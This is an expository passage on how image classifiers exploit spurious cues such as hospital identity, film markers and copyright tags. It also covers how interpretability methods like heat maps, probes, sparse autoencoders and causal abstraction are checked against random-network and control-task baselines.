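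The problem persists even when all the training images come from a single hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's portable X-rays into those from the wards and those from the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the ward images and 32.8% in the emergency department images. The emergency department used a different manufacturer's scanners, and the archive stored their images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

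### Moving the pneumonia from one hospital to the other

A network can identify the hospital from the images, so they contain that information, but the pneumonia network may not have used it. In the first table, even the networks trained at one hospital scored higher on the pooled images than on either hospital's images alone, so part of the 0.931 comes from the mixed test set rather than from training on both hospitals' images.

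A further experiment deals with both points. Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, and they trained and tested a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, new images from both | AUC, Indiana |
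|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from its own hospitals. Unequal rates raised its score on new images from its own hospitals, whichever one had more pneumonia. This is strong evidence that the networks learned to use the hospital as a cue, because a network that just tended to give Mount Sinai images higher scores would have done worse when most of the pneumonia was at NIH. The gain did not carry over to Indiana, where scores fell, although their margins of error are wide and overlap.

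The rates differed partly because of labelling. Software labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports, and it counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. Most of these images also came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

The hospital predicted the diagnosis imperfectly at Mount Sinai and NIH, but in some data sets from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the source of an image predicted it almost perfectly, because the positive and negative images came from different collections. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the lettering on the film, therefore predicted the label.

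DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on data of this kind. The COVID-19 images came from an online collection taken largely from publications, and the negative images came from NIH. They also trained networks on a second data set, which they expected to have fewer spurious patterns because they built it from two collections covering a single region. Networks trained on either data set had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same set. When tested on the other set, networks trained on one had an AUC of 0.70, and networks trained on the other had an AUC of 0.76.

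The team tested harmless explanations for the gap. One was that the network had too much capacity, but logistic regression, a simple linear method, had just as large a gap. Another was that the two data sets defined COVID-19 differently, since many patients with a positive laboratory test have normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when the team counted only patients whose radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

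Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows that someone had drawn on the image, and the image edges. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by editing images. In one case, they replaced the marker on a COVID-19 image with one from a negative image, and the network's output fell from 10.00 to 4.37. The output is the logarithm of the odds, so the swap divided the odds of COVID-19 by about 280. The odds were still about 79 to 1 in favour of COVID-19, so the marker was only part of what the network used. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect than swapping the markers.

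The images also contained signs of the disease. The team trained a second kind of network to alter negative images until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the markers and the image borders, but it also changed the haziness of the lungs as a radiologist would expect.

### The horse and the copyright tag

Researchers often call this kind of behaviour a "Clever Hans" effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Hans as a horse that seemed to understand human language but was actually reading his questioners' faces, and could not answer when he could not see them.

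The best-known case in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares two classifiers of everyday photographs on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises small patches of the image statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. The two were about equally good on horses, with average precision (a measure of ranking quality) of 81.6% for the deep network and 80.5% for the older method.

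The deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same website, and nobody had noticed this in years of using the collection. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the deep network's answer and heat map did not change noticeably. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". It is therefore wrong to describe this case as a failure of deep learning, as people usually do.

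People had found the tag by looking at heat maps one at a time, which is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues wanted a method that could search a whole collection, and used the tag to test it. They computed a heat map for every horse picture, shrank the maps to 20 × 20 squares, and linked each map to the few most similar to it. If a classifier recognises horses in several distinct ways, the linked maps should form separate groups.

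The researchers estimate the number of groups from a matrix, L = D − W. The entry of W for two maps is 1 if they are linked and 0 if not, and D lists how many links each map has. L has one zero eigenvalue for each group that has no links to the others. For example, four maps linked in two pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so the researchers look for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

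For the Fisher vector classifier, the method found four groups of horse pictures. One group showed a horse and rider, and another showed hurdles and other equipment. The other two had the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. The clustering therefore found a fault the team already knew about.

It also found a new one, this time in the deep network. The network needed square images, so the team had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and one group of heat maps highlighted it. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. A person still had to decide which groups were suspicious, but there were only a few groups to check.

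### Equal scores and different behaviour

The two horse classifiers were built on different methods and, unsurprisingly, used different cues. Networks with the same architecture and training data can also use different cues. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The two-weight linear model that could fit its one training example in many ways is a very small case of this.

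To see how much it matters, they trained 50 copies of a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then tested all 50 copies on ordinary images and distorted versions of them. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation across the copies.

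| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 |
| Brightened | 60.7 ± 0.3 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 |

The copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Choosing the copy that scored best on ordinary images would not have helped, because the team found no reliable link between that score and accuracy on the distorted images.

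Medical networks showed the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The networks' AUCs varied significantly more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration clearly differed on the new one.

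Training a model on more data beforehand reduces the loss of accuracy but doesn't remove the variation between versions. The team tested a larger image model trained on 300 million images before its final training on ImageNet. Its accuracy on pixelated images was much higher, at 55.5%, but the standard deviation across versions was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images. The team also made 100 versions of the language model BERT, each trained to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human judgements about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, but some linked professions with the gender that usually holds them much more strongly than others did. The correlation between a version's gender associations and American employment statistics ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Both models are small by current standards, and the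 figures may not apply to newer ones.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a structural failure, in which the best possible model for the training data has to use the unwanted cue. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The pooled pneumonia data also fit this description, because knowing the hospital improved predictions. Retraining such a model with another seed should produce the same fault. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a model that ignores the cue could score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. Retraining several times and comparing the results under changed conditions can help distinguish the two problems.

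### Searching for a fault without a description of it

The copyright tag suggests that explanations can catch such faults. But these stories come from cases where somebody found a fault, so they don't show how often explanations miss one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting the faults themselves. Julius Adebayo had also led the study that scrambled networks' weights.

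They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and identify ten dog breeds from photographs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class. To confirm that a network had learned the planted pattern, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that had carried the pattern in training, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every combination of pattern and class.

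The team tested three kinds of explanation. Four methods produced heat maps. A concept method, TCAV, measured how strongly a class depended on a concept that the user chose and illustrated with example images. The third kind ranked the training images by their influence on a decision.

The ideal heat map for a faulty network and a tagged image highlights only the tag. The next table compares the actual maps with this ideal in the bone-age task, using the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

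| Method | Faulty network | Sound network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps did highlight the tag, and guided backpropagation, which had failed the scrambling test, did so best. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it, so a user who saw it highlighted could not safely conclude that the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

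The concept method gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them, but the scores for other concepts, such as particular bones, did not reveal the fault. The ranking of training images helped only if the user started from an image that contained the planted pattern. Neither the heat maps nor the concept method detected the blurred backgrounds, even when the team knew what to look for.

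Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible spurious patterns. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
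|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. The researchers concluded that none of the methods was effective for users who did not know about the fault. Their figures are slightly more encouraging, because people without a warning gave the faulty classifier a 3 if they saw heat maps or concept scores, and a 4 if they saw no explanation. That suggests some unease, but a 3 is a neutral score and would be unlikely to stop a hospital from using a model.

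*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may help detect unknown faults after all. It compares the explanations of models with and without a spurious pattern. If the explanations differ, they contain some information about the fault, but a user with a single suspect model has no sound model to compare it with.

The horse case is compatible with these results. The tag was visible, sat in much the same place in many pictures, and appeared in images that the researchers inspected. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps can work under those conditions. Clustering helps to meet these conditions by bringing unusual groups of maps to a person's attention. It is less likely to help with a cue such as blur or scanner type, which has no particular location. Most regions of the NIH X-rays were enough to identify the hospital, so a network could recognise it from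 the lungs, and its heat map would look reassuring.

### Different faults need different remedies

A network that has memorised random labels and one that has learned to recognise the hospital can both have excellent training scores. The first has fitted noise, which testing on held-out images immediately reveals. Stopping the training early, stronger regularisation or more data can all help. Zech and colleagues stopped training as soon as performance on a separate set of images stopped improving, but their networks still exploited the hospital, because it was a real pattern that was also present in the held-out images. Adding more images from the same two hospitals would only have made that pattern easier to learn.

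Removing an unwanted regularity usually means changing the data. Equalising pneumonia rates closed the gap between the home and Indiana scores, but made the home score much lower. Developers can also examine a data set before training on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small models, each trained to distinguish COVID-19 images from negative ones using a single irrelevant property. They succeeded with sharpness and with contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' second data set, where networks still learned patterns that failed elsewhere. Tests for sharpness and contrast don't detect differences in markers or the position of the shoulders.

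Testing a network on data from another hospital is a better check, but the same misleading pattern can appear there too. DeGrave and colleagues point out that if more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could do well at both partly by recognising the patient's sex. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that relies on the tube may do well on past X-rays from every hospital but miss new patients who don't have a tube yet.

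## Features and concepts found in networks that were never trained

Where heat maps fall short, researchers can look in the network's activations for information such as the hospital's identity. They usually fit a model to the activations, such as a small classifier or a dictionary of features, but a flexible enough model can fit patterns that training did not put there. As with heat maps, one check is to apply the same method to a network with random weights.

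### Random tags for words

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. To train one, researchers run the network on many labelled inputs, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe on those activations and labels while leaving the network itself unchanged. If the property is a word's part of speech, a linear probe computes

s = Ah + b,

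where h is the list of activations for the word, A and b are learned, and s contains one score for each possible tag. The highest score wins. A more flexible probe has a hidden layer of ReLU neurons in between. If the probe tags words in new sentences accurately, it is natural to conclude that the network represents parts of speech.

But the probe itself may have learned the task, as Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If the activations still identify the word, a flexible probe with enough data can learn any labelling of words. To measure this, they randomly gave each word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The language model could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. This resembles the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues, but here the labels belong to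 words rather than single examples. A probe that has memorised them can therefore also score well on new sentences.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
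| The same with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of probe scored 93.0% on the random version and 92.3% on the real one. Dropout, then the usual way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

The flexible probe also often mistakenly tagged the "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two separate cues, the final "s" and the fact that the word is a name. If so, the distinction comes from the probe rather than from ELMo.

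They also probed an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe tagged the parts of speech of 96.3% of words correctly from this network and 96.6% from ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second layer. Individual words were harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe must have relied more on something else there, presumably something ELMo had learned, even though accuracy alone suggests that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

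Selectivity also has weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls, but argues that this control task is unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task. The task requires only each word's identity, so activations that identify the word contain what the probe needs.

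High selectivity rules out only one explanation for a probe's accuracy, that the probe memorised the words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

Control tasks are more convincing when researchers design them around a specific shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into the model. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average AUC margin of about 0.28 on the Llama model and about 0.26 on the Qwen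 model. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, though other shortcuts remain possible.

### Sentiment in an untrained BERT

The other kind of control keeps the real labels and randomises the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures.

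The paper repeats the demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation at each layer correlated with whether the review was positive, deliberately without correcting for multiple tests. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, but the standard correction would remove them. On average, one test in twenty passes this threshold when there is no real correlation.

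A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the standard correction does not account for this. The probe probably succeeds because an untrained BERT still gives each word its own vector, so the average of these vectors roughly records which words the sentence contains. The probe can then learn during its own training that "wonderful" suggests positive sentiment and "dull" suggests negative sentiment.

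To separate the probe's learning from the network's, the researchers used 1,000 sentences and trained probes on the real BERT and on 100 versions with random weights. They calculated

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

If the real network beats every random one, 100 random networks give p = 1/101, or about 0.01, and 20 are enough to get below 0.05. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. This doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. A list of the words in a review predicts its sentiment fairly well, so a random network is a strong baseline, and averaging over the sentence discards much of what a trained network could add. The trained network's advantage also tended to grow in the later layers.

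Two other probes passed the test. For parts of speech, BERT's middle layers scored significantly higher than the random networks, although this margin was much smaller than the one over guessing. The other probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%, clearly lower than for the trained model's final layers. The model had evidently learned something about geography in its later layers, but much of the information was already in the embeddings.

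### A dictionary for activations

A probe can find only the properties that someone has labelled. Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, by which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, with each feature as a direction in the space of activations and only a few active at a time. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of such directions. For an activation vector x it computes

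z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Vz + c.

Each number in z is the strength of one dictionary item, the matching column of V is that item's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes the autoencoder to use few items. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and x is (3, 4). The first two items together reconstruct x exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third item alone also reconstructs x exactly, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5λ, so training pushes the autoencoder toward using only that item. Researchers then collect the passages that activate each item most strongly and ask a language model to describe what those passages have in common.

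Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with a version that still had its starting weights, and with two versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance. One of these kept the trained word embeddings. As a negative control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation. Their autoencoders had 64 times as many items as the activations had dimensions. Instead of using the penalty, they kept only the 32 strongest items for each token.

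The team scored the descriptions by a method called "fuzzing". For each autoencoder, they had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 randomly chosen items. They then marked tokens in passages, and the marked tokens had activated the item in some passages but not in others. The language model had to tell the two kinds of passage apart using only the description. The score was the AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

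For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the negative control scored close to 0.5. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, which fits an earlier study in which such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text did not change the pattern. Bad autoencoders could also score well. On the 1-billion-parameter model, autoencoders with tiny dictionaries and only four active items reconstructed the activations poorly, but their descriptions scored about as well as the others.

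### One word at a time

Heap and colleagues' examples help explain the high scores. In the random networks, a typical item responded to a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". One responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The language model described it as responding to nouns for people or bodies with authority over something. Trained networks also had single-token items, including one for "Security", but some of their items were more general.

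To measure the difference, the team calculated an entropy for each item,

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the item's activation that falls on token t. An item that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. With base-2 logarithms, one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random ones it was generally lower and did not show that rise. High entropy alone is no sign of an abstract concept, because the negative control had high entropy throughout, with items that responded to unrelated tokens. But only the trained models had items that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

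Heap and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why random networks give such readable results. The first is that text already has the structure that autoencoders look for, and random layers preserve it. If an input is x = Dz, where only a few entries of z are active, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

One hypothesis is that random networks preserve structure already in their input, so the same few features are active and only their directions change. Another is that random networks strengthen this structure or even create it. In toy experiments, the output of a small random network was easier to describe with a few features than its input, even when the input was word vectors or plain Gaussian noise. The researchers found some support for both hypotheses but left open which matters more in transformers.

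If the first hypothesis is right, the autoencoder describes the random network correctly, since such a network does pass on the identity of each token, but it would be a mistake to attribute what the autoencoder finds to training. The team argues only that the average score doesn't show whether autoencoders find anything extra in trained models.

### Scores that reward vague descriptions

Some of the trouble comes from how explanations are scored. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. When shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the neuron is active only for the dogs and the cat.

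| Description | Share of active pictures that fit the description | Share of fitting pictures that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Looking only at the pictures that activate the neuron, a common way to check descriptions, does not distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the second measure does not distinguish "pet" from "dog". The right answer, "pet", scores highest on overlap, which is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do either.

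Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. One removes labels from a correct concept at random, making it too narrow, and the other adds labels at random, making it too broad. A good measure should give the altered concept a lower score. Only 5 of the 18 measures passed both tests, and AUC was not one of them. Their setting differs from fuzzing, so this does not by itself explain the random-transformer result, but it makes AUC a doubtful way to rank descriptions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) adds that structural shortcuts in public evaluation data can inflate such scores.

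### Random directions inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network it describes. They first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data, in which each point combined about 20 of 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Three designs reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 67% of the variance, but found almost none of the directions; one design recovered only 3. The fourth, TopK, which Heap and colleagues used, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features.

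They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B, keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, the directions of the dictionary items never changed. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The soft-frozen version did nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders. In one design it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary autoencoders, and in another its descriptions were 88% accurate, compared with 90%.

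Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but the soft-frozen version is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a perpendicular part of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and training determines where that part points. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a learned part of length 0.6 is large. Two measures do distinguish learned directions from random ones. When the directions could not move at all, the variance explained fell from 85% to 58%, and scores on a test of editing facts, such as changing the country Paris is in without changing its language, fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

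Sparse probing looks for the single dictionary item that best detects a concept, such as the language of a text. At one setting, autoencoders with fixed random directions and fully trained ones both scored 0.70 on this measure. With 73,728 items to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, much as some places in a dead salmon's brain scan matched the photographs it was shown.

The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a judgment of autoencoders in general. It proposes the frozen versions as a minimum standard. If a new design clearly beats them, there is better evidence that it has found real features.

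### Matching a network to an algorithm

Probes and autoencoders show what information the activations contain, but the network may not use all of it. To address this, researchers using causal abstraction propose an algorithm that the network might be carrying out, then intervene inside the network and test whether the effects match what the algorithm predicts.

Take a task with four items, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does:

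(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The proposed algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and answers "yes" if the two results are the same. For the input A, A, B, C, only the left pair matches, so the answer is "no". In a second input, D, E, F, F, the left pair does not match. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, takes the part of the activations that supposedly stores the result for the left pair in the second run, and copies it into the first run. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes", because both stored results are now "no match". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer.

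The result for the left pair may be spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore convert the activations to new coordinates with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. They swap some of the coordinates and convert back with φ⁻¹. They train φ to make as many swaps as possible succeed. In most studies φ has been linear, essentially a rotation.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that a suitable φ then exists for any algorithm and any network under five conditions:

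- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activations;
- at every layer, some activations produce each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third conditions make the match possible. Because each input has its own activations, φ can act as a lookup table that assigns them whatever value the algorithm's variable should have for that input. A swap may create a combination that no real input produces, and φ⁻¹ can then map it to any activations that give the required answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

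The last condition excludes untrained networks, but the experiments included them. One task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the bag to", where the answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map φ, the team matched this algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. On the four-item task, the match exceeded 80% for a small random network. The networks could not do these tasks, so the map must have produced the matches.

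Linear maps gave more informative results. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout training. The flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. For one algorithm for the four-item task, which begins by copying the first item, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible map was too small. The theorem shows that a match exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it with limited data.

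Restricting φ to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always. Without the restriction, a perfect match is almost no evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results here but admit that they cannot justify this formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network did, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves. Still, a map that works on new names and fails on random networks would be much better evidence than a high score alone.

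### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a common framework for these problems. It treats an explanation e as a simplified model that should answer questions about the network, and defines its error as

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e predicts),

where D measures the difference between two answers. Researchers have to choose the questions, the kinds of explanation they will allow, and D. In causal abstraction, the questions are swaps and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L. For a linear probe, the allowed explanations are linear maps and the error is the share of wrong labels. In practice, researchers can ask only a limited number of questions, so any explanation they find is an estimate and needs a margin of error.

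The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the sample or the random seed, or on uncorrected multiple tests | Correlations with sentiment in an untrained BERT |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits poorly | A linear map for information stored in a nonlinear way |
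| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Flexible maps that match one network to different algorithms |
| Mismatch with the claim | The measurement concerns something other than the claim | A probe detects a property, and the researcher concludes that the network uses it |

Ordinary statistical practice deals with the first kind, and randomised controls deal with much of the fourth. The right control depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while randomising one block of layers tests whether that block did. Researchers can also shuffle the labels, rotate the activations at random, or use a checkpoint from partway through training. Several of these controls take no more compute than a single run of the network, so they are practical even for large models.

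One objection is that each of these failures is specific to one method, and that better methods will fix it. The paper responds that the fixes so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, have mostly been statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. This fairly describes the cases above, though choosing a good control for each still took detailed knowledge of the method.

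The researchers concede that beating a random network is a low bar. They do not intend the framework for exploratory work, which generates hypotheses rather than testing them, or for studies of what people understand from an explanation. The framework also cannot stop anyone from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, though it would require them to report the choice. Nor does it solve non-identifiability, where several explanations fit equally well. The researchers consider this the deepest of the four problems and recommend reporting all the explanations that fit.

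## A tiny network with many correct explanations

A computer can list every explanation that fits a small network, but not a large one. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues listed the explanations for small networks trained on logic functions such as "exclusive or" (XOR). They wanted to know whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that the evidence allows only one. They found that several different explanations could meet the usual criteria perfectly.

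### Two algorithms with the same truth table

One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, and answers "yes" if exactly one is. Another checks for x₁ without x₂ and for x₂ without x₁, and answers "yes" if it finds either case.

| x₁ | x₂ | Either | Both | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
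| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms produce the last column, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Their intermediate columns differ, so a network's activations might reveal which one it uses. But a network can also contain both. Take one with four hidden neurons,

a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), d = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

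and the output

y = a − 2b + c + d,

where any y above ½ counts as "yes". Neurons a and b are the two-neuron network from the earlier example and carry out "either but not both", while c and d detect the one-sided cases.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Many researchers start by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that still gives the right answers when everything else is switched off. Of the 16 subsets of the four neurons, six give the right answer for all four inputs: ab, cd, abc, abd, bcd and the whole network. Only ab and cd are minimal, meaning that removing any neuron from them would cause a wrong answer, and they share no neurons.

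The next step is to interpret the circuit by giving each neuron a logical meaning that fits its activations. In the circuit ab, a is active when either input is true and b when both are. The output could then mean "either and not both", or "exactly one of *either* and *both* is true". These disagree only when "both" is true and "either" is false, which never happens. If high activations may also stand for "false", this circuit has eight valid interpretations. Most of them are the same idea in different words, so counting them exaggerates the disagreement. The difference between ab and cd is more serious because the two circuits use different neurons that do different things.

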